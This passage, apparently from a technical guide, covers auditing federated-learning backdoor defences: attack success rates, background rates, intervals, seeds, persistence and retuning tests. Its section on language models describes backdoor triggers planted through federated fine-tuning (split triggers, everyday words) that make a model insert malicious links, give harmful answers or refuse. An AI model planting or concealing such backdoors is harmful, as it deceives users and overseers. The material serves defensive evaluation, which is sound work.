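| Aggregation | Hair, ordinary attack | Hair, designed attack | Signs, ordinary attack | Signs, designed attack |
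|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

None of the rules came close to removing either backdoor. FLAME partly suppressed the sunglasses trigger but not the blue hat, so a defence that weakens one natural-object trigger may not weaken another. FilterFL also damaged the sign classifier. When only honest clients took part in training, the classifier's clean accuracy was 78.9 per cent under FilterFL, compared with 96.8 per cent under FedAvg.

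Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches make defences look better than they are. Their results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because they never tested a patch in the same set-up. They also report no ASR for an unpoisoned model. The hair classifier was only about 86 per cent accurate, and sunglasses might make it more likely to predict "black" even without a backdoor. That effect could account for part of the 52.1 per cent ASR under Multi-Krum, though it hardly matters where the ASR is 99 per cent.

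The colour of the object can also affect the result. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used the same hair task with ten clients, two of them malicious. The triggers were masks and sunglasses, each in black and in white. The attacker wanted black hair classified as blond in one set of runs and blond hair as black in the other. Each triggered picture came from an original with the same person, pose and background.

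The accessory colour closer to the target class had the higher ASR in all eight comparisons, four without a defence and four with Multi-Krum. White accessories worked better when the target was blond, and black ones when it was black. The differences ranged from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest difference, which is also the least certain, was between the masks with Multi-Krum and blond as the target. The black mask had an ASR of 71.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 35.5, and the white mask had 86.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 11.1. The consistent direction across all eight comparisons is better evidence than any single difference.

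Swapping source and target had a larger effect than changing colour in that part of the experiment. The black mask's ASR was 71.8 per cent when the target was blond and 99.8 per cent when it was black. Auditors testing for a backdoor that maps one class to another should therefore try both directions if they have the resources.

Again, there is no unpoisoned model for comparison. A classifier that has learned to associate dark pixels around the face with dark hair might respond to a black mask even without a backdoor. A difference in background rates would then look like a difference between backdoors. Showing all four accessories to the clean reference model is a simple way to check for this.

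Both studies used the same image-editing program to add accessories to the training and test pictures. A backdoored model could have learned traces of the editing as well as the object, in which case the ASR might be lower with real sunglasses. An auditor can test this with photographs of people actually wearing the object, and with edited pictures in which the program has changed something else.

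### Several triggers or targets at once

The phrase "one-to-one" has two meanings in this literature. Dao and colleagues use it for a backdoor that sends one source class to one target class. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for one trigger with one target. Its "N-to-one" attack likewise involves several triggers that must all be present, not several source classes. An audit report should therefore write out the backdoor's rule in full, including the triggers, source classes and target class.

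Wehbi and colleagues present FedBBA, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates look statistically unusual or who have behaved suspiciously before. They compared it with two other filters, RDFL and RoPE, on German and Belgian traffic signs. Of the 300 clients, 40 took part in each round, and up to 30 per cent of the participants were malicious. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, after 100 rounds. Without a defence, it was 100 per cent in every case.

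| Signs and defence | One trigger, one target | One trigger whose strength sets the target | Several triggers needed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, FedBBA | 10.8 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| German, RDFL | 42.4 | 67.0 | 75.6 |
| German, RoPE | 55.8 | 76.4 | 59.8 |
| Belgian, FedBBA | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Belgian, RDFL | 53.5 | 56.1 | 31.9 |
| Belgian, RoPE | 56.7 | 49.0 | 23.8 |

No arrangement was the hardest in every test. When the backdoor needed several triggers together, RDFL did much worse on the German signs and much better on the Belgian ones. FedBBA had the lowest ASR every time, but the smaller differences may be due to chance. Wehbi and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the German signs to choose settings. The setting they adopted had an ASR of 16 per cent after 100 rounds, while three neighbouring settings had 41, 21 and 45 per cent. Such uneven results suggest large variation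 between runs.

How an auditor can miss a backdoor depends on how its triggers and targets are arranged. If a model responds only when three triggers appear together, an auditor who tries them one at a time will find nothing. If the strength of a trigger determines the target, a test at one strength covers only one of the targets.

These experiments don't cover backdoors in which several source classes share a target, or in which a rule shifts every class. Liu and colleagues used fine-pruning to repair a spoken-digit backdoor that shifted every class by raising each answer by one, but the model was trained centrally. An auditor concerned about such backdoors in a federated model would need to plant them and test the defence directly.

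### Text phrases and language models

Dao and colleagues tested two small text models. One was a next-word predictor with almost the same pasta trigger as in the first section. The other classified short posts as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to label any post positive if it began with a particular sentence about the writer's ethnicity. The ASR stayed above 95 per cent in both models for 200 rounds after the attack ended. The researchers tested no defences on these models, so the experiment shows that the backdoors last but not how hard they are to remove.

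The second model also shows that ordinary errors in a two-class task can look like successful attacks. It was 72.7 per cent accurate before the attack. If it made errors at the same rate in both classes, it already labelled about 27 per cent of negative posts as positive, and the wording of the trigger sentence could raise or lower that rate without any backdoor. A defended model with an ASR of 30 per cent might therefore contain no backdoor.

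Large language models allow more kinds of target because they produce free text. *FedGraph* (October 2026), a study of defences for federated fine-tuning, uses four: a wrong classification, a harmful answer that the model should have refused, a negative tone, and a refusal to answer. Its triggers include a fixed trigger, a time-dependent trigger, and a trigger split between the instruction and the user's message. A test that puts triggers only in the user's message would miss the split trigger.

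Ordinary words can also serve as triggers. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot adds a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contains a word such as "Firstly". An instruction in the conversation, rather than poisoned training, caused this behaviour, so the example is not evidence that a federated model learned it.

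The evidence needed depends on the target behaviour. A clean model should almost never produce a specific malicious link, so even a few cases are strong evidence that the backdoor remains. Clean models do produce refusals and negative remarks, so the auditor has to send the same requests, with and without the trigger phrase, to both the defended model and the clean reference model, and compare how often these responses appear. Counting only one wording of a refusal would miss the others.

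These triggers and targets differ so much from those in image tests that a defence's success against image patches does not show that it will protect a language model, so an auditor needs results on text. *FedGraph* includes FLAME and FreqFed in its experiments, two filters that Ye and colleagues tested mostly on images, so its results are a more relevant comparison for a language model than any of the image results above.

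### A minimum matrix for a small budget

Training takes most of the compute in an audit, and extra queries add little. A small audit of an image model should therefore plant a few very different backdoors and use queries to test variations of each. Four rows are enough to cover the largest differences in the evidence.

| Trigger to plant | Target | Reason to include it | Variations that need only queries |
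|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Every class to one | It allows comparison with most published tests and took hold without a defence in both image tasks of Dao and colleagues | Other positions and sizes, and every possible target class |
| Rare inputs | One class to one | Krum stopped the patch on handwritten characters but not this | Ordinary members of the same class |
| Natural feature | One class to one, with the feature's colour close to that of the target | None of five aggregation rules brought its ASR below 50 per cent in *Beyond Corner Patches* | Other colours, real photographs, and the same object with other classes |
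| Optimised pattern | Every class to one | Defences that stopped simpler triggers often failed against it | The same pattern on the clean reference model |

With five seeds, each of the four rows needs five undefended and five defended runs. The clean reference models contain no trigger, so all four rows can share one per seed, which brings the total to 45 training runs. The auditor should train the undefended models first, because if a backdoor doesn't work without a defence, the defended runs in that row can't show whether the defence removes it.

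If an audit can test only one division of the data among clients, that division should be non-IID and as close as possible to the intended deployment. A test using only IID data would have missed Multi-Krum's failure against IBA on traffic signs.

The matrix leaves out split patches because they need a special schedule and separate tests of each piece. It also omits shifted classes and multiple trigger-target pairs. An auditor could use the stored predictions to tell if one of the four planted backdoors had changed its target, but not whether the defence could stop a backdoor that used shifted classes or multiple pairs from the start. For a language model, a reasonable substitute for the matrix is to use an unusual phrase and an everyday word as triggers, each with two targets. One target is a specific piece of added text, which has a very low background rate, and the other is a refusal,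 which has a higher one.

An auditor limited to 25 runs should keep the fixed patch and the rare inputs, with five seeds each, rather than spread the runs over all four rows. Dao and colleagues tested both triggers against the same defences and found some of their largest differences there. The evidence on natural features lacks a patch for comparison, and an optimised pattern can have such a high background rate that a few runs are hard to interpret.

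## Measuring whether the backdoor still works

Once the auditor has chosen the triggers and targets, testing whether the known trigger still works (Claim 1) is mostly a matter of counting. For each trigger and target, the auditor:

1. adds the trigger to unused inputs from the source classes;
2. runs the same inputs through the defended model, the clean reference model and the undefended poisoned model;
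3. counts how many inputs each model assigns to the target;
4. calculates the difference between the defended and clean models, with an interval for the effect of chance, and compares it with the margin δ;
5. repeats this with new training seeds, if the audit is of the defence and not just of one model;
6. repeats it after set numbers of further honest rounds, which tests the part of Claim 2 that concerns time.

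### Leaving out the target class

The attack success rate excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the auditor included them, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger would score 10 per cent instead of 0 per cent on a test set with ten equally common classes.

More generally, suppose a share *q* of the test inputs belongs to the target class, and the model still recognises a share *r* of those when they carry the trigger. The incorrect count then gives

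$$(1-q)\,\mathrm{ASR} + q\,r$$

The table shows the result in per cent for equally common classes and *r* = 1.

| True ASR | Incorrect count, 2 classes | Incorrect count, 10 classes | Incorrect count, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 51.2 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 |

The error is small when the backdoor works and largest when it is gone, so someone who tests the code only on an undefended poisoned model is unlikely to notice it. The error can be much larger when the classes are uneven. In one of the network-traffic datasets that Tusar and Sazid used, 96 per cent of the traffic is harmless, which is also the attacker's target class, so a perfect detector would score 96 per cent on the incorrect count.

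Readers can't tell from a published figure alone which count the researchers used. With ten classes, a reported 12 per cent could be the true ASR, or it could be the result of the incorrect count when the true ASR is 2.2 per cent. Subtracting the clean reference model's figure, calculated with the same incorrect count, removes most of the problem, because the *qr* terms cancel if both models recognise the target class equally well. The difference is then only a tenth too small.

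Some papers state the rule they followed. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* and *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark of repairs for centrally trained models, both exclude the target class. The code may still not follow the stated rule, since official attack code can contain errors like those Dao and colleagues found.

Two artificial predictors can quickly test any code that computes attack success rate (ASR). A predictor that always returns the true label must score 0%, and one that always returns the attacker's intended label must score 100%. If the code wrongly counts inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, the first predictor will score 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

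### Finding the background rate

In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured the background rate in an experiment for a summer school. They started with an image model that could already recognise ten kinds of simple sketch. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only its last layer for 50 rounds. The trigger was a white 32-pixel pattern in the bottom-right corner, and the target was "donut". They added the trigger to the 4,500 test sketches that did not show a donut, so one sketch changes the ASR by 0.022 percentage points. The table gives the ASR in per cent after the last round.

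| Malicious clients | FedAvg | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 10 | 21.87 | 1.76 |
| 5 of 10 | 31.27 | 4.02 |
| All | 54.71 | 50.20 |

The top row gives the background rates. For a model defended by FLTrust, the right comparison is 0.47 per cent (21 sketches), the rate for a model that also used FLTrust but had no malicious clients.

With one malicious client, the undefended model misclassified 33 triggered sketches as doughnuts, compared with 19 without an attack. The attack created almost no backdoor, so FLTrust's 0.62 per cent is little evidence that it protects the model.

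With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the ASR from 21.87 to 1.76 per cent, but the defended model still assigned 79 sketches to the target, nearly four times the background count. The incorrect count would have hidden most of this difference, giving 11.6 per cent for the defended model and 10.4 per cent for the clean one if both had also recognised all 500 triggered doughnuts.

The training logs are consistent with the higher attack success rate. FLTrust never gave any client a weight of zero in these runs. When half the clients were malicious, they still held 26.6 per cent of the aggregation weight on average under FLTrust, compared with 50.1 per cent under FedAvg.

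A background rate applies only to one combination of trigger, target, data and training method. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's experiment, it was 1.85 per cent with similar data and 12.71 per cent with differing data. An auditor who used the lower rate for a model trained on differing data would wrongly conclude that a clean model had a backdoor.

The test inputs should also be new to the model. Perifanis and Pavlidis report that 79.8 per cent of their test sketches were in the starting model's training data. Comparisons between their runs are still valid because every run used the same sketches, but the background rate might be higher on sketches the model had not seen.

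### Putting an interval around the result

Suppose the defended model assigns none of 300 triggered images to the target. If the true ASR is *p*, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.99 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the ASR is therefore about 1 per cent. When *n* is large, the upper bound for zero successes in *n* trials is approximately 3/*n*.

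This calculation assumes that the images are independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 1,000 test images for each semantic backdoor came from only three photographs. If all versions of a photograph gave the same result, there would effectively be three trials, and zero successes would give an upper bound of 63 per cent.

Claim 1 concerns a difference, so the clean model's rate needs to be part of the calculation too. Let $\hat p_D$ and $\hat p_C$ be the measured rates of the defended and clean models, each on *n* inputs. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference is

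$$(\hat p_D - \hat p_C) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_D(1-\hat p_D) + \hat p_C(1-\hat p_C)}{n}}$$

For FLTrust with three malicious clients, the difference is 1.3 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 1.7. The result depends on the margin that the auditor chose beforehand:

- With a margin of 0.5 points, the model fails, because the whole interval lies above the margin.
- With a margin of 2 points, it passes, because the whole interval lies below.
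- With a margin of 1 point, the test is inconclusive and the auditor needs more inputs.

A statistically insignificant difference from a clean model doesn't show that a defence has removed the backdoor. A test on 20 images will rarely find a significant difference between a clean model and one with a weak backdoor, but the confidence interval for that difference will be so wide that it extends above any useful margin.

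The formula is unreliable when the counts are close to zero. If neither model assigns any of 300 images to the target, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives about −1.3 to 1.3 percentage points. The formula also treats the two sets of results as independent. Since both models process the same images and tend to make mistakes on the same ones, a method for paired data usually gives a slightly narrower interval.

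The auditor needs more images when the background rate is higher. Suppose the two models have the same true rate and the margin is 1 percentage point. To give the defended model an 80 per cent chance of passing, the auditor needs about 800 images if the background rate is 0.5 per cent and about 7,500 if it is 5 per cent.

### Why seeds matter more than test images

Even a very narrow interval describes only one trained model. It doesn't show what would happen if the server trained again and happened to select different clients. An auditor who wants to judge the defence needs several training runs.

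Seeds often matter less in centralised training. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how detectable backdoors are, trained models on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, using five seeds for each. For three of the attacks, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. In federated learning, the seed can also determine how many poisoned updates reach the server and when. The ASR can vary widely, as it did for the handwritten-digit network from the second section, where it averaged 36.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 49.2.

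Let σ be the standard deviation of the ASR between runs and *p* its average. If the auditor trains *S* models and tests each on *n* images, the standard error of the average ASR is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{S\,n}}$$

For the digit network, with 9,000 test images per run, the first term alone gives an error of 22 percentage points and the second alone gives 0.2. Using ten times as many images would leave the total at 22 points, but training ten times as many models would reduce it to 7.

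The average is also misleading here. Three runs with an ASR of 0 and two with 90 would have a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 49, almost exactly the reported figures. A reader who saw only the mean would think the backdoor works about a third of the time, when it may not have done so in any run. For this reason, Lian and colleagues report the range across seeds and the number of seeds that agree in direction, as well as the mean difference.

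The most useful figure for assessing a claim of removal is the number of runs in which the defence failed. If the defence succeeds in five runs out of five, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45 per cent. Bringing that bound below 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a failure. Few audits can do that many, so auditors who report only five runs should state that they can't rule out frequent failures.

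An audit should also test repairs on poisoned models trained with different seeds. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* repeats each repair with three seeds, drawing a new sample of clean data each time, but always starts from the same poisoned model. This shows how consistently the method repairs that model, but one trained with another seed might be harder to repair.

### What five agreeing seeds can prove

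With so few runs, a sign test is a simple way to check whether a difference has a consistent direction. Suppose the defended model is equally likely to have a higher or lower ASR than its matched clean reference. The probability that all five seeds point the same way is then

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

This is the two-sided *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce agreement at least this strong in either direction. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Five seeds are too few to get below that in this test, however large the effect, but six seeds that all agree give 0.031.

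The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so a difference of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 60. If all five defended models score above their clean references, this is a warning that some of the backdoor may remain. A mixed result doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because two models could score slightly below their references while the other three still have a working backdoor.

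Tests that use the size of the differences can be more sensitive, but they rely on more assumptions. Tusar and Sazid compared their defence, RepGuard, with FLTrust over six seeds when clients' data were extremely uneven. The average ASR was 48 per cent with RepGuard and 86 per cent with FLTrust. A paired *t*-test, which assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, gave *p* = 0.008. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the direction of each difference and its rank by size, gave *p* = 0.06.

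RepGuard's ASR had a standard deviation of 31 points in these runs. If that spread came from a mixture of successful and failed attacks, a normal distribution would fit the data poorly. RepGuard probably had an advantage, but six runs are too few to be sure. Its average ASR was 36 per cent in a pilot with three seeds and changed considerably as the sample grew.

### Keeping test information out of the defence

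Running more seeds doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares. Tusar and Sazid call their evaluation "leakage-free" because the defence uses only information it would have in deployment. They say earlier evaluations, including a previous version of their own, had several such flaws.

| Flaw | Their change | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset | They used only the training data to set the scale | The test data would otherwise influence the model's inputs during training |
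| Taking the server's trusted data from the clients' pool | They set aside at least 1,024 separate samples | The defence could otherwise look good because it already holds some of the clients' data |
| Giving the filter the attacker's exact trigger | They withheld the trigger, except in a separate comparison | A real server wouldn't know it |
| Reporting a single seed | They trained with six seeds and used paired tests | One run may be unusually good or bad |

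They also sampled rows at random instead of taking the beginning of each file, where the order of the classes could bias the data.

With these changes, none of the defences completely removed a backdoor. On the main dataset, with a strong trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) was 95.0 per cent for plain FedAvg, 93.0 for FLTrust and 96.7 for RepGuard. RepGuard improved classification, with a macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight, of 0.683 compared with 0.626 for FLTrust.

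The result was different in the dataset where 96 per cent of traffic is harmless. FedAvg had an ASR of 99.9 per cent, FLTrust 58.6, and an extended version of RepGuard 40.0. The gap between the two defences was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). The paper's tables omit the ASR of an unpoisoned model, which could be high here because a detector that rarely encounters attacks may often label them harmless. Some of the extended RepGuard's 40 per cent could therefore be errors that an unpoisoned model would also make.

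Tusar and Sazid say removing each flaw changes the conclusions. Their results support this for the trigger, as the comparison in the second section showed, and for the number of seeds. They didn't put the other flaws back one at a time, so it is unclear how much the rescaling or the shared trusted data inflated earlier results.

### Choosing when to measure

An ASR describes the model after one particular round, and researchers condense the curve over many rounds in several ways.

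| Measure | What it describes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ASR | The highest value in any round | A brief spike looks the same as a lasting backdoor |
| Average over the last rounds of the attack | Typical strength while attackers are active | It can hide a rise, a fall or large swings |
| ASR after the attackers leave | What remains after a given number of honest rounds | The result depends on the number of rounds |
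| Lifespan | How long the ASR stays above a threshold | A backdoor just below the threshold counts as gone |

Lian and colleagues call success during an attack "exposure, not persistence". To measure persistence, they start counting at $T_{\text{last}}$, the last round in which the server included a malicious update, and define

$$\mathrm{ASR}\text{-}t = \mathrm{ASR}\left(w_{T_{\text{last}}+t}\right)$$

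where $w_{T_{\text{last}}+t}$ are the model's weights after *t* more rounds with only honest clients. They recommend giving the clean accuracy for the same round. Of the 19 attack studies they reviewed, 12 included no measurement of this kind.

Averages work best when the ASR has stopped changing. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* gives the mean and standard deviation over the last 100 of 200 rounds to describe the steady state, but only a plot or a second measurement would show that the model had reached a steady state. In the sketch experiment with five malicious clients, the ASR under FLTrust was still rising, from 3.00 per cent in round 40 to 4.02 per cent in round 50, and an average over those rounds would have hidden the rise. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that FLTrust slowed the backdoor substantially without eliminating it.

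The standard deviation over rounds cannot replace the standard deviation over seeds. Consecutive rounds start from nearly the same weights, so 100 rounds of one run can give similar results even if a run with a different seed would end very differently.

A low average ASR at the end of an attack doesn't guarantee a low ASR later. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the robust learning rate defence held a fixed-patch backdoor to an average ASR of 11.3 per cent over the last 30 attack rounds, yet the backdoor had a lifespan of 97 rounds after the attack.

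To test the part of Claim 2 about time, the auditor keeps the defence running after the attackers leave and continues training with honest clients only. The clean reference model gets the same number of extra rounds, because its background rate may change too. Lian and colleagues measured at 0, 25, 50 and 100 rounds, which is a reasonable schedule if the budget allows it. The auditor should choose the measurement rounds in advance, because otherwise they may end the test when the ASR happens to be low.

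The claim holds only if the model passes at every point. Requiring several passes makes a clean model more likely to fail somewhere by chance, but it doesn't make it easier for a backdoored model to pass. A narrow failure at one point is a good reason to repeat that measurement on fresh inputs. All these tests use the model as it is after honest training, so they don't measure whether it would relearn the backdoor unusually fast.

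### How a 40 per cent backdoor can count as dead

Researchers usually set the threshold for lifespan at 50 per cent. If the ASR stays at 40 per cent for a thousand rounds after the attackers leave, the lifespan is zero, even though an attacker who could try repeatedly, with independent results, would need only two or three attempts on average to succeed. This can happen in practice. When Dao and colleagues tested a split patch without a defence, its ASR averaged 37.8 per cent late in the attack and its lifespan was zero.

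*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Four clients, one of them malicious, trained a model to recognise abnormal events in surveillance video. The attacker used low light as the trigger, so that the model would classify abnormal events in dark scenes as normal. The researchers tested 20 configurations with five runs each and recorded how long the ASR took to fall below various thresholds and stay there. The table shows one configuration, in which the malicious client attacked only intermittently and the server used FedAvg.

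| Threshold | Rounds after the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 or fewer |
| 40% | 20 or fewer |
| 30% | 40 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 20% | Not within 919 rounds |

At the 50 per cent threshold, all 20 configurations settled within the first 20 rounds, so they look equally harmless. At the 20 per cent threshold, two of them never settled.

Peak ASR gives yet another ranking. With FedAvg, continuous attacks peaked at 77.1 per cent on average and intermittent ones at 56.7. However, the intermittent attack in the table took 250 rounds to settle below 25 per cent, while the matching continuous attack took only 53. Kaur and colleagues conclude that intermittent poisoning creates a more durable backdoor. Their averages support this for FedAvg but not for FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. With FedProx, continuous attacks took 136 rounds to settle on average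 and intermittent ones took 119.

They also conclude that honest training alone can't remove these backdoors. That may be true, but their tables don't show how often an unpoisoned model misses abnormal events in dark scenes, which are harder to classify anyway. If it misses 20 per cent of them, a poisoned model whose miss rate settles at 20 per cent has lost its backdoor completely. The test set contained only 190 abnormal videos. Even if all of them were dark, a measured rate of 25 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, too wide to distinguish it reliably from 20.

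The exact definition of lifespan can matter as much as the threshold. For intermittent attacks with FedAvg, Kaur and colleagues report that the ASR took an average of 120 rounds to fall below 25 per cent and stay there, but also that it was at or above 25 per cent in an average of 336 rounds after the attack. Both figures can't be true of the same curve, because an ASR that stays below the threshold from round 120 can't reach it in more than 120 rounds. They probably smoothed the curve for the first figure and counted individual rounds for the second. The ASR varied from round to round with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a curve averaging 20 per cent would rise above 25 fairly often.

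An auditor can avoid most of this ambiguity by setting the threshold at the background rate plus δ and stating whether the count uses single rounds or a moving average. If the ASR hasn't settled below that threshold when a 919-round test ends, the correct entry is "more than 919 rounds". Using 919 as the backdoor's lifespan when averaging runs would understate how long the backdoor lasts.

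## Testing whether a silent backdoor is still in the model

A low ASR does not settle Claim 3, even if it lasts through further honest training. The two tests for a dormant backdoor are the retuning test of Min and colleagues, which involves retraining the model, and the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) of Zhu and colleagues, which is based on examining the model's neurons.

### The retuning test

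On CIFAR-10, the test has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 training images, add the trigger to between one and ten of them, and give those the target label.
2. Train the defended model on all 1,000 images for five passes.
3. Do the same to a clean reference model.
4. Measure the ASR of both models on unused images.

The ordinary images are there to protect clean accuracy. The triggered images are too few to teach the backdoor to a clean model, but they may be enough to revive it in a model that already contains it.

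Min and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the training images, repaired the models in several ways and averaged three runs of each experiment. They used four attacks. The trigger was a small checkerboard patch in the first, faint noise over the whole image in the second, and an invisible pattern that differed from image to image in the third. In the fourth, a clean-label attack, the poisoned images kept their correct labels. Retuning used five triggered images for the first attack, one for the second, ten for the third and two for the fourth. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after retuning, in per cent. Before retuning, it was below 6 per cent in every case.

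| Model | Patch | Noise | Varying pattern | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Repaired using the true trigger | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP: prunes suspicious neurons | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU: trains the model to resist misleading input changes | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM: fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
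| FST: resets the last layer and fine-tunes | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF: reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |
| PAM: the remedy that Min and colleagues propose | 3.90 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 8.31 |

The five existing repairs ended with average ASRs of between 84 and 98 per cent.

A repaired model can also pass the test. When Min and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the images, the model pruned with ANP had an ASR of 0.82 per cent on the noise trigger after retuning, below the clean model's 2.77 per cent. On the patch trigger, the ASR returned to 87.11 per cent with the same method. An auditor therefore has to run the test separately for each trigger.

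### Why repair with the true trigger held

The true-trigger repair is the substitute for a clean reference model described in the second section. Min and colleagues made it by adding the trigger to 10 per cent of their clean images and fine-tuning the backdoored model for 20 passes. Its results show that a repair can withstand retuning.

To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $w_U$, with those of the repaired one, $w_D$:

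$$w(t) = (1-t)\,w_U + t\,w_D$$

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the backdoored model to the repaired one. With most repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) along this line passed 20 per cent once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the true-trigger repair, the ASR stayed very low until the backdoored model made up more than 80 per cent.

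Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early. The repaired weights have a low attack success rate (ASR) but are still close to the backdoored model along this line, and a little retuning restores the backdoor. Repair with the true trigger moves the weights further from the backdoored model.

Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to produce the same effect without the true trigger, using triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. At each training step it moves temporarily from the current weights *w* a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, to

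$$w + \rho\,\frac{w_U - w}{\lVert w_U - w\rVert}$$

There the backdoor is stronger. PAM works out which change would reduce the errors at that point, then applies the change to *w*.

This experiment supports the explanation better than the line alone does, because it changes the supposed cause. When Min and colleagues raised ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, the ASR for the noise trigger after retuning fell from 33.29 to 0.30 per cent. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.03 to 91.99 per cent. They also combined the reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's training method, which trains the weights to tolerate small changes in any direction. The ASR after retuning was then between 92 and 100 per cent, so the direction of the step seems to matter.

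But the true-trigger repair may have held because it teaches the model to ignore the trigger, which is different from forgetting it. A model that had forgotten the trigger should relearn it about as fast as a clean model learns it, yet for two of the four attacks the repaired model's ASR ended below the clean model's. The differences were only 3.2 and 0.9 percentage points and might be due to chance.

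PAM also falls slightly short of Claim 3 under a strict margin. Its ASR after retuning exceeded the clean model's by 3.7 points on the patch, 2.1 on the varying pattern and 7.0 on the clean-label attack. Its ASR averaged 7.48 per cent on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet dataset, although the paper's text gives an average below 4.5 per cent on all three datasets.

### A later replication

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They are a different group from the one that proposed the BEC, and were presenting their own repair, BI-BAU, which trains the model on input changes designed to resemble the backdoor. The table gives ASRs in per cent. SAU is another adversarial method, and RNP another pruning method.

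| Repair | Average before retuning | Average after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | 0.44 | 10.04 | 70.80 |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.91 | 12.48 | 33.77 |
| PAM | 12.86 | 45.18 | 82.50 |
| ANP | 17.07 | 51.35 | 99.34 |
| RNP | 27.22 | 52.98 | 99.84 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 | 97.70 |
| SAU | 10.83 | 77.73 | 96.90 |

The main finding held up in the replication, where most repaired models again relearned the backdoor quickly, but some individual results differed. After ANP, retuning on the patch brought the ASR to only 3.60 per cent, whereas Min and colleagues measured 100 per cent. Heavier pruning may be one reason, since ANP reduced clean accuracy by 3.75 points in the replication, compared with 0.44 for Min and colleagues at the same poisoning rate.

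PAM did much worse in the replication, with 58.10 per cent on the patch compared with 1.47 per cent in the original at that rate. The two groups may also have used different retuning data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues say they added ordinary images equal to 0.02 per cent of the training set, which would be ten images instead of about 1,000. The figure could be a misprint for 2 per cent. If it isn't, triggered images made up a third of the retuning data for the patch.

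BI-BAU's results are probably optimistic. Its designers chose some settings separately for different attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, its ASR on the patch after retuning was 54.98 per cent.

The highest figure for the true-trigger repair, 70.80 per cent, came from a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. Zhu, Wei and colleagues say that clean models resisted retuning, but their results table doesn't include any. The 70.80 per cent could therefore mean that the repair left part of the backdoor in the model, or that any model can learn this trigger from two examples. The same ambiguity could affect an audit that uses a true-trigger repair in place of a clean reference model.

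### Separating relearning from ordinary learning

Any model will learn a backdoor if it is trained on enough triggered images. Min and colleagues warn that using ten images with the patch, instead of five, would significantly raise a clean model's ASR. In *TARE*, a study of how much repairs reduce accuracy, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained models from scratch with only ten poisoned images. A trigger blended into the whole image reached an ASR of 11 to 16 per cent in these models, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in models never trained on it.

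The auditor should therefore set the number of triggered images on the clean reference model before touching the defended one. A suitable number leaves the clean model's ASR near the background rate. Let $\mathrm{ASR}_D(k)$ be the defended model's ASR after retuning with *k* triggered images, and $\mathrm{ASR}_C(k)$ the clean model's. One way to express the result is

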